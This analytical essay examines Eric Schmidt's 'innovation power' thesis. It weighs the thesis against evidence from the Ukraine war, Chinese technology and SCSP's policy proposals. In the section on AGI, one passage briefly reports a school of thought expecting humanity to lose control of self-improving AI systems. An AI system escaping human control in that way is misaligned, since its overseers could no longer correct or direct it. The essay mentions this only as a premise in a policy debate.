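# Eric Schmidt's "innovation power" thesis: AI capability as the basis of geopolitical power

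## What Schmidt argued in 2023

Innovation power is a state's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies. The term comes from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who used it to explain international politics in *Innovation Power*, an article in the March/April 2023 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that military, economic and cultural strength now rest on this ability, that artificial intelligence (AI) matters to it more than any other technology, and that innovation power will decide the rivalry between the United States and China.

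Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, according to a biography on file with the U.S. Congress (2023). When the essay appeared, he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a bipartisan non-profit think tank. SCSP's purpose was to recommend ways to keep America competitive as AI and other new technologies reshape security, the economy and society, according to its announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021).

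### The argument in steps

1. A state has innovation power if it can invent new technologies, adopt them and adapt them. All three verbs count. On this definition a country with brilliant laboratories and a government that cannot buy software would not have much of it.

2. Innovation power yields older kinds of power through three channels. Advanced weapons add military strength. Widely used platforms, and the technical standards behind them (shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together), give economic leverage. Leading research and attractive products add cultural appeal. Schmidt's main examples are Ukraine's use of technology against a larger Russian army and the rise of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

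3. Invention, adoption and adaptation form a loop. People who use a new technology discover its faults and its unexpected uses, engineers adapt it, and the lessons go into the next invention. A state that completes the loop faster than its rivals pulls ahead of them.

4. Earlier technologies had a threshold. Once a country had mastered steelmaking or nuclear fission, it stood roughly level with the others that had done so, and the head start of the pioneer lost most of its value. Faster aeroplanes, in Schmidt's comparison, did not help anyone to build still faster aeroplanes.

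5. AI has no such threshold. Scientists use it to make discoveries in other fields, and engineers use it to build better computers and better AI. Each advance therefore shortens the road to the next one.

6. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any mental task that a human can do, is the extreme case. The first country to build it would gain a massive advantage over the rest.

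7. It follows that the country which innovates faster will prevail in the contest between the United States and China, and that the next five to ten years will be decisive. The essay closes with proposals for the US government on that footing.

The opening definition is very broad, so a country that invents little but copies quickly and uses what it copies well has plenty of innovation power. The claim about AGI is only about invention, since it depends on who gets there first. A reader could accept the definition and the loop and still expect the better adopter to beat the better inventor. The thesis also becomes circular if whoever wins the rivalry is judged afterward to have been the better innovator. It avoids this only if someone can measure innovation power before the outcome is known.

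Schmidt has been inconsistent about how innovation power relates to other kinds of power. In the essay, innovation strengthens both hard power (military strength) and soft power (the appeal of a country's culture and values). But in a 2023 interview about the essay, at a conference of the Australian think tank ASPI, he contrasted innovation with both, saying the future would be "driven by innovation and not by hard power and soft power". The essay's version is easier to defend, because a drone is still a weapon, and a state that invents a good one has to manufacture it in large numbers before it can affect a war.

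### Older accounts of power

Most earlier writers measured power by what a country has. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, a study that the research organisation RAND made for the US Army, went through half a century of these measures. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* appeared in 1948, listed geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, morale, and the quality of diplomacy and government. Others settled for one number, such as national income or energy consumption. The Correlates of War project, whose index dates from 1972, added up population, industrial capacity (energy use, iron and steel) and military capability (spending and size of forces), and expressed each country's total as a share of the world's. Ray Cline's formula of 1975 was

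P = (C + E + M) × (S + W),

where C stands for population and territory, E for the economy, M for the military, S for strategy and W for national will. Because Cline multiplied, a large country with no strategy and no will would score zero.

Apart from strategy and will, these are mostly stocks, meaning quantities that exist on a given day. Innovation power is closer to a rate, since it concerns how fast the stocks will grow and improve. Which matters more depends on how long the contest lasts. Tellis and colleagues point out that existing forces are enough to rank states where wars are short or one side is plainly stronger. In a long struggle between near equals, the capacity to turn a society's resources into new military strength matters at least as much. The rivalry between the United States and China looks like a long struggle, which supports Schmidt's argument. A sudden war over Taiwan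 next year would depend much more on stocks.

The idea that innovation makes great powers also predates 2023. Tellis and colleagues, drawing on historians and political scientists such as Paul Kennedy and Robert Gilpin, had concluded that national power comes from dominating the cycles of economic innovation and using the proceeds to build effective armed forces. They included adoption and adaptation under "national performance", which covers how well a state and its society convert resources into usable power. They also noted that the Soviet Union had scored well on some of the aggregate indices before it collapsed.

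Schmidt's own contribution is the claim that AI makes the innovator's advantage compound. In the older view, one country dominates a cycle and another may dominate the next. Schmidt argues that leading in one cycle helps a country win the next. He also comes close to giving a single factor overriding importance, which Morgenthau warned against. The compounding would have to be strong to justify that.

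### What changed after 2022

A year before the essay, in the *Daedalus* article *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, Schmidt (2022) attributed advantage in the same rivalry to network platforms, digital services that grow more valuable as more people use them. Users move to the bigger service, competitors fade, and a handful of providers remain. Countries that depend on a foreign platform then face the possibility that its home government will threaten to withdraw it. The 2023 essay also describes a self-reinforcing lead, but one that grows through research rather than through the number of users.

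Schmidt was also more worried about accidents in the earlier article. Much of it covers AI weapons that behave in ways their makers did not foresee, automated escalation and the stability of nuclear deterrence, and it recommends that rivals explore mutual limits. Schmidt favoured a partial separation in trade with China, cutting the links that create security risks but keeping joint research that benefits both sides. He thought China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. His argument does not involve AGI.

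Schmidt's explanation of why arms control for AI would be hard is in tension with the later essay. He wrote that creating a sophisticated system takes a great deal of computing power, but spreading or running one generally does not. Once trained, a system is easy to copy and can run on fairly small machines. He expected AI to end up everywhere, which would also make it hard for a country to keep a lasting lead.

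### The claim about AGI

The essay claims that the first country to reach AGI gains a massive advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger version of this claim, held by one school of thought. In this view, once AI systems take over AI research, the pace of progress depends only on how good the available systems are at that research. The country with the best systems would improve them fastest, and its lead would grow at an accelerating rate, so even a small lead at that point would become insurmountable.

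This argument depends on two unstated premises. The first is that the leading country stays in control of what it has built. The same paper describes a rival school that expects humanity to lose control of such systems, in which case the leading country would gain nothing by winning the race. The second is that followers improve only by their own efforts. If they can use the leader's results, it no longer follows that "any gap can only widen."

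The claim still had considerable influence. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell credited Schmidt with doing more than anyone to shape a new consensus in Washington, which assumed that competition with China is all that matters, that AGI is close, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that America's hold on advanced chips is its great asset. In Farrell's view, the other assumptions depended on the idea of a self-improving system, because a permanent scientific lead would justify almost any short-term losses from restricting China. Farrell doubted that AGI was near or that governments could control the technology so tightly. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, was also sceptical of a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for world domination.

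Schmidt has since wavered on the race for AGI. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he joined Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning the United States against a government crash programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. They preferred deterrence, transparency and international cooperation. This does not really contradict the essay, since a race for AGI is dangerous largely because each side believes that coming second would be a disaster. In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu went further in a New York Times article, which Farrell quotes at length. They called the timing of AGI uncertain and warned that a fixation on it could leave America behind China, which was busy using the AI it already had. By December, in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) was again writing that AGI "could shift the global balance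 of power", though he now described the race for it as one of several overlapping contests.

### Leading and copying

In the 2023 essay, Schmidt says innovation leads to more innovation, which should lengthen a lead. He also says technologies now spread faster, so a leader has less protection than before. Both may be true, but they have opposite effects on a lead, and the conclusion depends on which effect is stronger.

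A lead that "feeds on itself" widens in relative terms only if the leading country grows at a higher percentage rate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that the ratio between two countries stays the same if both grow at the same constant percentage rate. Forethought expects AGI to widen leads between whole economies, because countries could then turn output into more labour, and more labour into more output.

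An example with invented numbers illustrates the two forces. A leader starts at technological level 1.2 and a follower at 1.0. Each has an annual growth rate of 10% times its current level, so in the first year the leader grows by 12% and the follower by 10%. In the version with copying, the follower also closes a fifth of the remaining gap at the end of each year.

| Year | Leader | Follower, no copying | Ratio | Follower, copying | Ratio |
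|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 4.08 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 3.73 | 1.10 |

Without copying, the ratio rises from 1.20 to about 1.25 in two years. With copying it falls to about 1.15, although the leader is exactly as inventive as before. For a leader at L and a follower at F, a year of growth and copying multiplies the absolute gap by

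0.8 × (1 + 0.1 × (L + F)).

At the start this comes to 0.976, so the gap shrinks slightly. The gap begins to widen once L and F add up to more than 2.5. The ratio starts rising much later, after reaching its lowest point in year seven, and is back at about 1.12 in year ten. By year seven the leader is growing by about 40% a year, while the follower still copies at the old pace. A rule of this kind therefore favours the leader eventually, if growth keeps accelerating and copying doesn't speed up. The second condition is doubtful, since AI that speeds up research might also speed up copying other people's research.

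Forethought regards copying as the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. Forethought says the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 likewise copied and improved on American training techniques. When companies sell access to their models, outsiders can train on the answers. Spies and hackers steal what is not for sale, and rivals can buy a chip or a robot and take it apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could pull away from everyone else, but only with a concerted national effort to stop its technology from leaking out, which would mean forbidding its own companies to make profitable sales. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, are a modest beginning.

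Schmidt describes a contest between two countries, which leaves out trade among allies. If allies pool their markets and inventions, the competitors are blocs. By Forethought's figures, the United States has about a quarter of world output and would lose such a race alone against all other countries combined. Together with its allies, it has more than half.

Copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI race in which the follower advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a share of the gap each month. In the paper's scenario, the follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from copying. Even if the leader stops advancing, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks. These figures come from assumptions about a hypothetical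 future, not measurements, but the mechanism is general.

So a follower that copies well may stay second and still deny the leader the kind of advantage Schmidt has in mind. The leader's advantage can be massive and lasting only if self-reinforcement happens faster than copying. Whether it does is an empirical question that depends on how much AI speeds up the making of better AI and how many months pass before a rival can do the same.

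## The essay's evidence: the war in Ukraine and Chinese telecommunications

Schmidt cites Ukraine's resistance to the Russian invasion of February 2022 as evidence that innovation produces military strength, and Huawei's sales abroad as evidence that it produces economic leverage.

### What Schmidt credits to technology in Ukraine

Schmidt attributes much of Ukraine's survival to technology, alongside its people's resolve, Russian weakness and Western support. The Ukrainian government moved its critical data to the cloud so that it could keep working if missiles hit its ministries. It adapted Diia, an app for government services, so that citizens could submit photographs and videos of Russian units. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, kept the country connected. When Russia began to send Iranian-made drones, Ukraine acquired its own drones to intercept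 them.

Ukraine invented little of this technology. Diia is Ukrainian, but Starlink and many of the weapons came from the United States. Ukraine excelled at adopting and adapting technology, which Schmidt's definition of innovation power includes.

His most striking figure concerns the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which Ukraine sank in April 2022. He compares two Neptune anti-ship missiles, at $500,000 each, with a cruiser worth $750 million:

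$750 million ÷ (2 × $500,000) = 750.

The calculation leaves out the cost of finding the ship, the radars and launchers, the years of developing the missile, and any missiles that miss. If only one missile in ten gets through, Ukraine needs about twenty to score two hits, which costs $10 million and lowers the ratio to 75 to 1. Adding a hypothetical $90 million for intelligence and equipment lowers it to 7.5 to 1. The attacker still spends far less than the defender loses, so the basic point holds. The bigger problem is that Schmidt chose a successful attack, and a fair ratio for the weapon would also count the attacks that sank nothing.

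Ukraine's destruction of the road bridge across the Kerch Strait in November 2026 gives a better idea of the total effort a strike can take, since the missiles were only a small part of it. Three earlier attempts had caused only temporary damage, according to Hill (2026) in the newsletter *Ukraine Update*. This time Ukraine planned for months, then spent weeks destroying radars, jamming equipment and air defences before sending waves of drones and several types of missile, including Neptunes, over two nights.

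### Biddle's objection

Stephen Biddle, a professor of international affairs at Columbia University, thinks the war in Ukraine resembles older wars much more than technology enthusiasts suppose. In a 2023 opinion article for Military Times, he argued that some of the tools are new but have mostly produced familiar results, because armies adapt. After the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, the Russians learned to jam the GPS signals that guide the rockets, making them far less accurate. Biddle thinks changes in behaviour matter even more. Soldiers spread out, take cover and hide, so potentially devastating weapons kill far fewer of them than they otherwise would.

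Biddle supports this by comparing tank losses and artillery casualties with those of earlier wars. In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year in 1943 and 122% in 1944 (the figures exceed 100% because they include replacements), yet few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Biddle estimated that Ukraine's artillery had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds fired, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He describes this growth as slow and almost linear.

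The artillery figure is less reliable than the tank figures. It is based on the Ukrainian defence ministry's estimate of Russian casualties and the assumption that artillery caused 85% of them. If the ministry overstated casualties, the true rate is lower, which would support Biddle's argument. But a rise from two to eight is a fourfold increase, which "evolutionary" somewhat understates.

Biddle had made a better argument the year before, in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022). Both sides had much the same kinds of weapons all year, he pointed out, but results varied enormously. Russia took more than 110,000 square kilometres in under a month against thin or unprepared defences. In September, Ukraine recaptured over 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv in less than two weeks, but its offensive at Kherson, against deep and well-prepared positions, made only limited progress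 for over a month. New technology cannot explain the difference between Kharkiv and Kherson, but the depth of the defences, the reserves behind them and the quality of the troops can.

The following summer's events fitted this account. Ukraine attacked again, Russia defended in depth, and the offensive failed. Biddle blamed the failure on the Russian defences in a later essay, which Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies summarised in *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*.

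However, Biddle and Schmidt are partly answering different questions. Biddle explains why some attacks succeed and others fail, while Schmidt wants to know why Ukraine has survived. Comparing Kharkiv with Kherson does not show how either battle would have gone without satellites and drones. If both sides adapt, new weapons may make little difference to the result even if either side would lose without them.

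Schmidt later took a stronger position, which is more vulnerable to Biddle's objection. In 2024 he and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that autonomous weapons and algorithms would dominate future wars, and that numbers of soldiers and the quality of tanks, ships and jets would no longer decide them. At a conference in Saudi Arabia that year he said of America's stored tanks, "Give them away. Buy a drone instead." *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning (Some Of) The Wrong Lessons*, a critique in the HKS Student Review, quotes both statements and compares them with the war as it stood in late 2024. Ukraine was desperately short of shells and soldiers. Russia was refurbishing tanks from the 1960s and using thousands of North Korean troops. The Turkish TB2 drone, famous in the first months of the war, had become far less useful once the Russians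 learned to counter it. Drones had not made the battlefield transparent either, since Ukraine achieved almost complete surprise when it invaded Russia's Kursk region that August.

### The war in 2025 and 2026

Biddle's artillery statistics now look dated. Nick Carter, a retired general who led the British armed forces until 2021, writes in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026) that drones had become the biggest killer on the battlefield by January 2026. He still agrees with Biddle about the outcome. Ukraine used drones to make up for the artillery and infantry it lacked, but drones could not take and hold ground, and the result was a stalemate that reminded Carter of the First World War.

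Carter compares drones and AI to the tank, which the British first used in 1916. The Allies did not work out how to combine it with infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft until 1918, and the combination was worth far more than the tank alone. He expects the same pattern with drones and AI, and thinks doctrine, training and military culture will matter more than the devices. Schmidt could fairly reply that working out how to use a new weapon is what he means by adaptation, but then innovation power would cover nearly everything that distinguishes a good army from a bad one, and Biddle would have little left to disagree with.

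Russia has also adapted during the war, which complicates the picture of a quick Ukraine and a slow Russia. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine, reports that Russia built effective drone forces after a slow start and was always strong in electronic warfare. In Schmidt's loop of invention, adoption and adaptation, the faster side should increase its lead, but in Ukraine each side has repeatedly gained an advantage and then lost much of it.

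By the autumn of 2026 the war was going worse for Russia. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reported that Russia had its highest monthly personnel losses since the full-scale invasion began in October, and lost 2,980 troops on 8 November alone. Such wartime counts are hard to check. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, estimated an 80–95% chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. It also recorded a net loss of territory for Russia in the last week of November, the sixth in a row, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that Russia captured ground in several places that week and Ukraine gained none. The movements were small in any case. Near the town of Dobropillia, the Russian-held ground closest to an important road had stayed 1.4 kilometres from it for a week.

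Technology has made more difference away from the front line. Ukraine sank the *Moskva*, cut the Kerch road bridge, and has repeatedly struck air bases, arms factories and oil refineries deep inside Russia. Hill reports that Ukrainian drones halted shipping in the Sea of Azov in July 2026. These targets are large, valuable and hard to hide, so the defences Biddle describes (dispersion, cover and concealment) do not protect them well. Schmidt's argument is therefore more convincing about attacks on ships, bridges and refineries than about the trenches, where innovation has helped Ukraine hold on but has not produced a breakthrough like the one at Kharkiv.

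Ukraine also relies on other countries' innovations to fight. Responsible Statecraft calls access to American satellite surveillance and Starlink a decisive advantage, and in 2024 Ukraine depended almost completely on Western aid for shells, tanks and infantry vehicles. When Ukraine signed a large drone deal with an American company in July 2025, Bloomberg's *Ukraine Signs Deal With US Drone Producer Swift Beat* (Kudrytski, 2025) noted that President Volodymyr Zelensky was also due to discuss a halt in US weapons deliveries with Donald Trump. Ukraine is skilled at adopting technology, but its suppliers hold part of the resulting power because they can stop deliveries.

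### Schmidt's drone companies

The American company was Schmidt's Swift Beat, and he signed the deal as its chief executive, according to the President of Ukraine's announcement, *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The deal provided for hundreds of thousands of drones in 2025 and more in 2026, including interceptors and reconnaissance quadcopters. Ukraine was to receive them with priority and at cost. Schmidt has also funded D3, an accelerator for Ukrainian start-ups. A trade report, UAS Vision's *Ukraine and Eric Schmidt's Swift Beat to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems*, links him to a network of companies apparently structured to limit public visibility.

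Schmidt therefore makes the kind of weapon that he urges governments to buy. Selling at cost suggests that profit from Ukraine is not his main motive, but a company whose drones have been effective in a war can expect other customers. Although this financial interest does not refute his argument, readers of his more sweeping statements about tanks should know about it.

The drones seem to work. According to Ukrainian military sources cited in a Kyiv Post report, which is excerpted in skybrian-links' *AI drones from Ex-Google CEO help Ukraine down Russian Shaheds*, Swift Beat's three models accounted for roughly 90% of the Shaheds (Iranian-designed attack drones) that interceptor drones stopped. That figure excludes Shaheds that Ukraine stopped by other means. A Militarnyi headline, *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors*, broadens the claim, crediting interceptors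 backed by Schmidt with nine in ten of all the Shaheds that Ukraine shot down.

### Huawei in Africa

Schmidt's example of economic leverage is Huawei, which supplied about 70% of Africa's 4G mobile networks. He infers that governments that depend on Chinese equipment will hesitate to criticise Beijing.

The market share does not establish this. Many African governments also borrow from China and trade heavily with it, and either could explain their silence. The causation might also run the other way, if governments already on good terms with Beijing are more inclined to buy from Huawei. A proper test would compare the same governments before and after they bought the equipment, or similar governments that chose different suppliers. Schmidt's inference is plausible, because replacing a national network is slow and expensive, but he offers neither comparison.

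The United States has used this kind of leverage against Huawei. In May 2019 it put the company on a trade blacklist, and Google then cut new Huawei phones off from its app store, YouTube and Gmail. Huawei responded by building HarmonyOS, an operating system that at first relied on Google's Android but later did not. By late 2025 its latest versions ran on 36 million devices, according to Kennedy's *The Power of Innovation* (2026). Threatening to withdraw a technology may be very effective, but withdrawing it gives the target a strong reason to find a replacement.

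### Kennedy's test of the general claim

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied whether China's technological progress has given it more international power. He drew on several years of fieldwork, quantitative data, Chinese policy documents, and anonymous interviews with executives, engineers and officials. He hypothesized that the more China succeeds at innovation in an area, the more capability and influence it has there. The alternative is that other things matter more, such as existing military strength, political institutions and diplomatic experience.

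This design avoids the risk of circularity in Schmidt's thesis. Kennedy first assesses how well Chinese industries innovate, then looks separately at military capability and diplomatic influence. He sorts industries by whether Chinese companies succeeded and whether they fitted into the global industry ("conforming") or upset it through subsidies or new technology ("disruptive").

| Category | Example | Evidence from Kennedy |
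|---|---|---|
| Conforming success | Pharmaceuticals | China's share of the world's clinical trials rose from 25% in 2019 to 39% in 2023 |
| Disruptive success | Electric vehicles | Their share of Chinese car sales rose from about 5% in 2019 to about 50% in 2024 |
| Conforming failure | Commercial aircraft | China had delivered 16 of its C919 airliners by the end of 2024, fewer than Boeing or Airbus makes in a month |
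| Disruptive failure | Advanced semiconductors | Reportedly 20–40% of the chips on a wafer work at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, against 90% at Taiwan's TSMC |

All four industries received generous state support, so money does not explain the differences. Kennedy finds that China does best where the technology is moderately difficult, production runs are huge and engineers can learn by making small improvements. Car makers can learn this way from tens of millions of vehicles a year, but the world buys only a few thousand airliners, and a serious crash could put a new aircraft manufacturer out of business.

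A country therefore does not have a single level of innovation power in the way it might have a single level of national income. Attempts to measure it with one number produce odd results. In the 2025 Global Innovation Index, which Kennedy reproduces, South Korea ranks fourth and China tenth, yet China has more international power, in large part because of its size. Kennedy also finds that high-tech progress has not raised China's economic growth, and that productivity gains now contribute almost nothing to it. This is a problem for Schmidt's thesis if innovation is supposed to lead to power by strengthening the economy.

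### Influence over mobile standards

Technical standards should be a favourable case for the thesis. Schmidt names them as a source of economic leverage, and Kennedy chose to study them because if technological strength matters at all, it should matter there.

China's influence on mobile standards has grown since 2G, when it paid royalties to use the technology. For 3G, the international bodies approved a Chinese standard alongside a European and an American one, but only networks in China used it. Chinese proposals then became part of the global 4G standard. For 5G, between 2015 and mid-2022, Huawei submitted more technical proposals than any other company and had more of them accepted. Huawei also ranks first, ahead of the American company Qualcomm, in an analysis of patents essential to 5G with data up to September 2024. Chinese organisations hold 19 leadership posts in 3GPP, which writes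 the specifications for mobile networks, compared with 13 for European companies and 12 for American ones.

But Kennedy did not find a single case in which China had dominated an entire international standard at the expense of American and allied companies. In 3GPP, each member has one vote, however many people it sends. Counting proposals also exaggerates Chinese influence, because some participants split one proposal into several or submit poor ones, which the other members routinely dismiss. Qualcomm, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that its own contributions are more central to 5G and cites its larger number of licensing agreements.

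Chinese companies do not always want the same thing either. When China promoted a standard for compressing audio and video, many of its device makers preferred standards developed mainly in America and Europe, because they wanted to sell their products everywhere. In 2003 China had tried to impose a home-grown alternative to Wi-Fi, but failed after almost all the leading companies, including China's Lenovo, opposed it.

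American attempts to shut Huawei out did more for China's technological independence than China's own efforts had. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, several standards organisations suspended or restricted the company, then reversed those decisions within days. American companies feared that talking to Huawei would break the law, so they participated less in some meetings, and Washington took years to reassure them. Meanwhile, Huawei began work on NearLink, a possible replacement for Bluetooth and perhaps for Wi-Fi. Kennedy does not think NearLink is certain to succeed, but wider fragmentation would improve its chances.

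Innovation has thus brought China royalties and strong influence over how mobile networks develop, but this falls far short of the power to silence other governments. Shared standards may even make buyers less dependent on any one supplier. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, set out to make equipment from different manufacturers work together, partly to get around Chinese dominance of network hardware. Chinese companies have since become major participants in the alliance.

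### Military-civil fusion

Kennedy's other test concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of using commercial technology for its armed forces. President Xi Jinping took charge of it personally in 2017. The results have been uneven, and Kennedy is cautious about them because so much is secret.

China's military has improved dramatically over two decades, but Kennedy attributes most of the improvement to its traditional state-owned arms companies. The policy is aimed mainly at ordinary supplies and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its dedicated funds totaled a little over $100 billion between 2010 and 2024, while military spending was an estimated $3.2 trillion. Huawei spent about twice as much on research and development as all those funds combined.

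Commercial companies have probably contributed substantially to AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones. Researchers at Georgetown University compiled almost 3,000 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 15 most successful bidders, 11 were state-owned companies or other regular military suppliers, but over 70% of the companies that won at least two contracts were ordinary commercial AI firms.

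The main obstacle is the military's distrust of private companies. Chinese law gives the state wide powers over them, but the military has hesitated to work with them because it doubts that they can keep its secrets. So even an authoritarian government that wants help from its country's inventive companies can find it hard to get their technology into the military.

Kennedy concludes that technological progress has clearly increased China's international power. His evidence supports this better for standards than for weapons, where the older arms industry was responsible for most of the gains and his alternative hypothesis is fairly well supported. Commercial technology also spreads beyond the country that invented it. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for commercial drones and denies supporting their military use, but armed forces around the world buy and modify them.

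## SCSP's programme for the US government

Schmidt was advising the US government on technology well before he wrote his essay. According to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), a short biography, he led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020 and chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) from 2018 to 2021. Congress had set up the commission to study what AI meant for national security. SCSP grew out of the commission, and several of SCSP's proposals are revised versions of the commission's.

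### From the commission to SCSP

In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 article, lists the commission's main demands: more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

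The commission then closed, but Schmidt committed his own money to keep its staff working together, *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reported in October 2021. In late 2025, 14 of the 23 staff members on SCSP's team page had worked for the commission, as had its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari. Fortune reported in June 2025 that Schmidt was still SCSP's main funder and that it operated as a subsidiary of one of his family's foundations.

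SCSP follows the model of the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, as Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in SCSP's 2023 report *Generative AI*. Henry Kissinger, later the US secretary of state, led the earlier project with Rockefeller money, and it proposed strategies and new government bodies for the early Cold War. In both cases, a very rich family paid for private research meant to shape public policy.

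Schmidt still chaired SCSP in May 2026. SCSP (2026) called him its chair in the caption to a video of his talk at its AI+ Expo, posted on 13 May. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same talk, called him the former chair. SCSP is more reliable on its own leadership, and the Chinese outlet may have been thinking of the commission.

### The innovation flywheel

SCSP worked out Schmidt's loop of invention and adoption in more detail in SCSP's *Innovation Power for the Generative AI Flywheel*, a 2023 memo to the president and Congress. It concerns generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. The innovation flywheel is SCSP's name for the loop in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI. It has four stages:

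1. Generative AI combines with other fields, such as biotechnology, energy and manufacturing, and produces new applications.
2. People see what the applications can do and realise how much AI has to offer.
3. Companies and governments change their priorities to take advantage of it.
4. The new priorities, along with separate work on computing, improve what goes into AI: hardware, algorithms, data and skilled people. Better AI follows, and the cycle starts again.

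The memo's best example of the first stage is AlphaFold, a system from Google's DeepMind that predicts protein structures. Within a year of its release in July 2021, scientists had used it on nearly all catalogued proteins.

In the second and third stages, people change their minds and organisations change their plans. This makes the flywheel slower than the self-improving AI behind the strongest claims about AGI, because a hospital or a ministry can take years to reorganise. It is also more plausible, since AI doesn't have to do the research alone. But it doesn't guarantee that the country that invented the AI will get the benefits. SCSP points out that the first drug discovered and designed by AI began phase 2 clinical trials in China.

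SCSP concedes that the flywheel could slow down. Developers might run out of new data for training larger models, and synthetic (AI-generated) data might be a poor substitute. AlphaFold depended on large public datasets, whereas the data in many other fields is scattered, private or scarce. SCSP replies that generative AI will help people foresee such obstacles and design around them. This is partly circular, because a shortage of data would also hold back generative AI. A more convincing remedy in the same memo is for federal science agencies to build good datasets for each field.

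The memo ends by calling AI a general purpose technology, which, like electricity, raises productivity only once many sectors use it. If so, leadership depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention, and on how willing a society is to change. But five of the memo's eight proposals are mainly about research projects or research budgets. Other memos in the 2023 report cover adoption by the armed forces, diplomats and intelligence agencies.

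### The main proposals

SCSP wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to run a national technology strategy. An Office of Global Competition Analysis would study how the United States compared with its rivals and would continue across administrations. Private companies could take part voluntarily through a non-profit forum.

SCSP proposed that the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories form more partnerships with business. Start-ups would get access to the laboratories' supercomputers, and the laboratories would learn from industry. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already had a centre for such work, with IBM among its partners. The difficulty was funding, which the department would probably have had to take from existing programmes.

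SCSP also proposed several "moonshots", large government projects with a single ambitious goal. One, "AlphaStrategy", would link predictive models from many fields to advise the country's leaders on national security. To show this could work, SCSP cites a commercial model that predicted the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine almost to the day, but one correct forecast is weak evidence unless we know how many wrong ones the model made.

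The largest request was for federal spending on research and development (R&D) to reach 1% of GDP by 2026, which SCSP said would take about $83 billion more over two years. To show that the money would go far, it cited an estimate that each extra federal dollar raises total American R&D by $8, because private investment follows. For the whole increase, that would mean

$83 billion × 8 = $664 billion,

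or about three-quarters of everything that the American government, companies and universities together spent on R&D in 2022. There may be good reasons to spend the $83 billion, but this is not a believable one.

### Offset-X and the 2024 strategy

Offset-X, the military strategy SCSP first published in 2022, applies the same thinking to war. An "offset" is a technological advantage that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Robert Work, who sits on SCSP's board, promoted a third offset when he was deputy secretary of defence.

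Offset-X would spread American forces across networks of smaller units, team soldiers with autonomous machines, keep military software ahead of the enemy's and find ways to defeat enemy drones. The war in Ukraine particularly supports the focus on defeating drones. But cheap drones are an awkward choice of offset against China, the home of the drone maker DJI. SCSP acknowledged part of this problem in May 2024, when it wrote that the war had exposed America's inability to supply new equipment such as drones in large numbers.

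That admission comes from SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), which imitates NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out the American strategy for containing the Soviet Union. SCSP considers carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, or mobilising the technology, economies and armed forces of the free world, and chooses the third. It still treats China as the main rival, but now groups it with Russia, Iran and North Korea as an "Axis of Disruptors".

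AGI had been a distant prospect in the 2023 report, and in 2024 it became a priority in its own right. SCSP asked for a national task force with four jobs:

- assess how close the United States and its rivals are to AGI, and what stands in the way;
- prepare workers, schools and the rest of society for its effects;
- propose policies for developing and using it safely;
- coordinate with allies.

Most of this would be worth doing even if another country built AGI first. But SCSP also wanted to speed up AGI's development, and cited the Manhattan Project as an example of what America can do when it mobilises. Less than a year later, Schmidt warned against an AGI project modelled on it.

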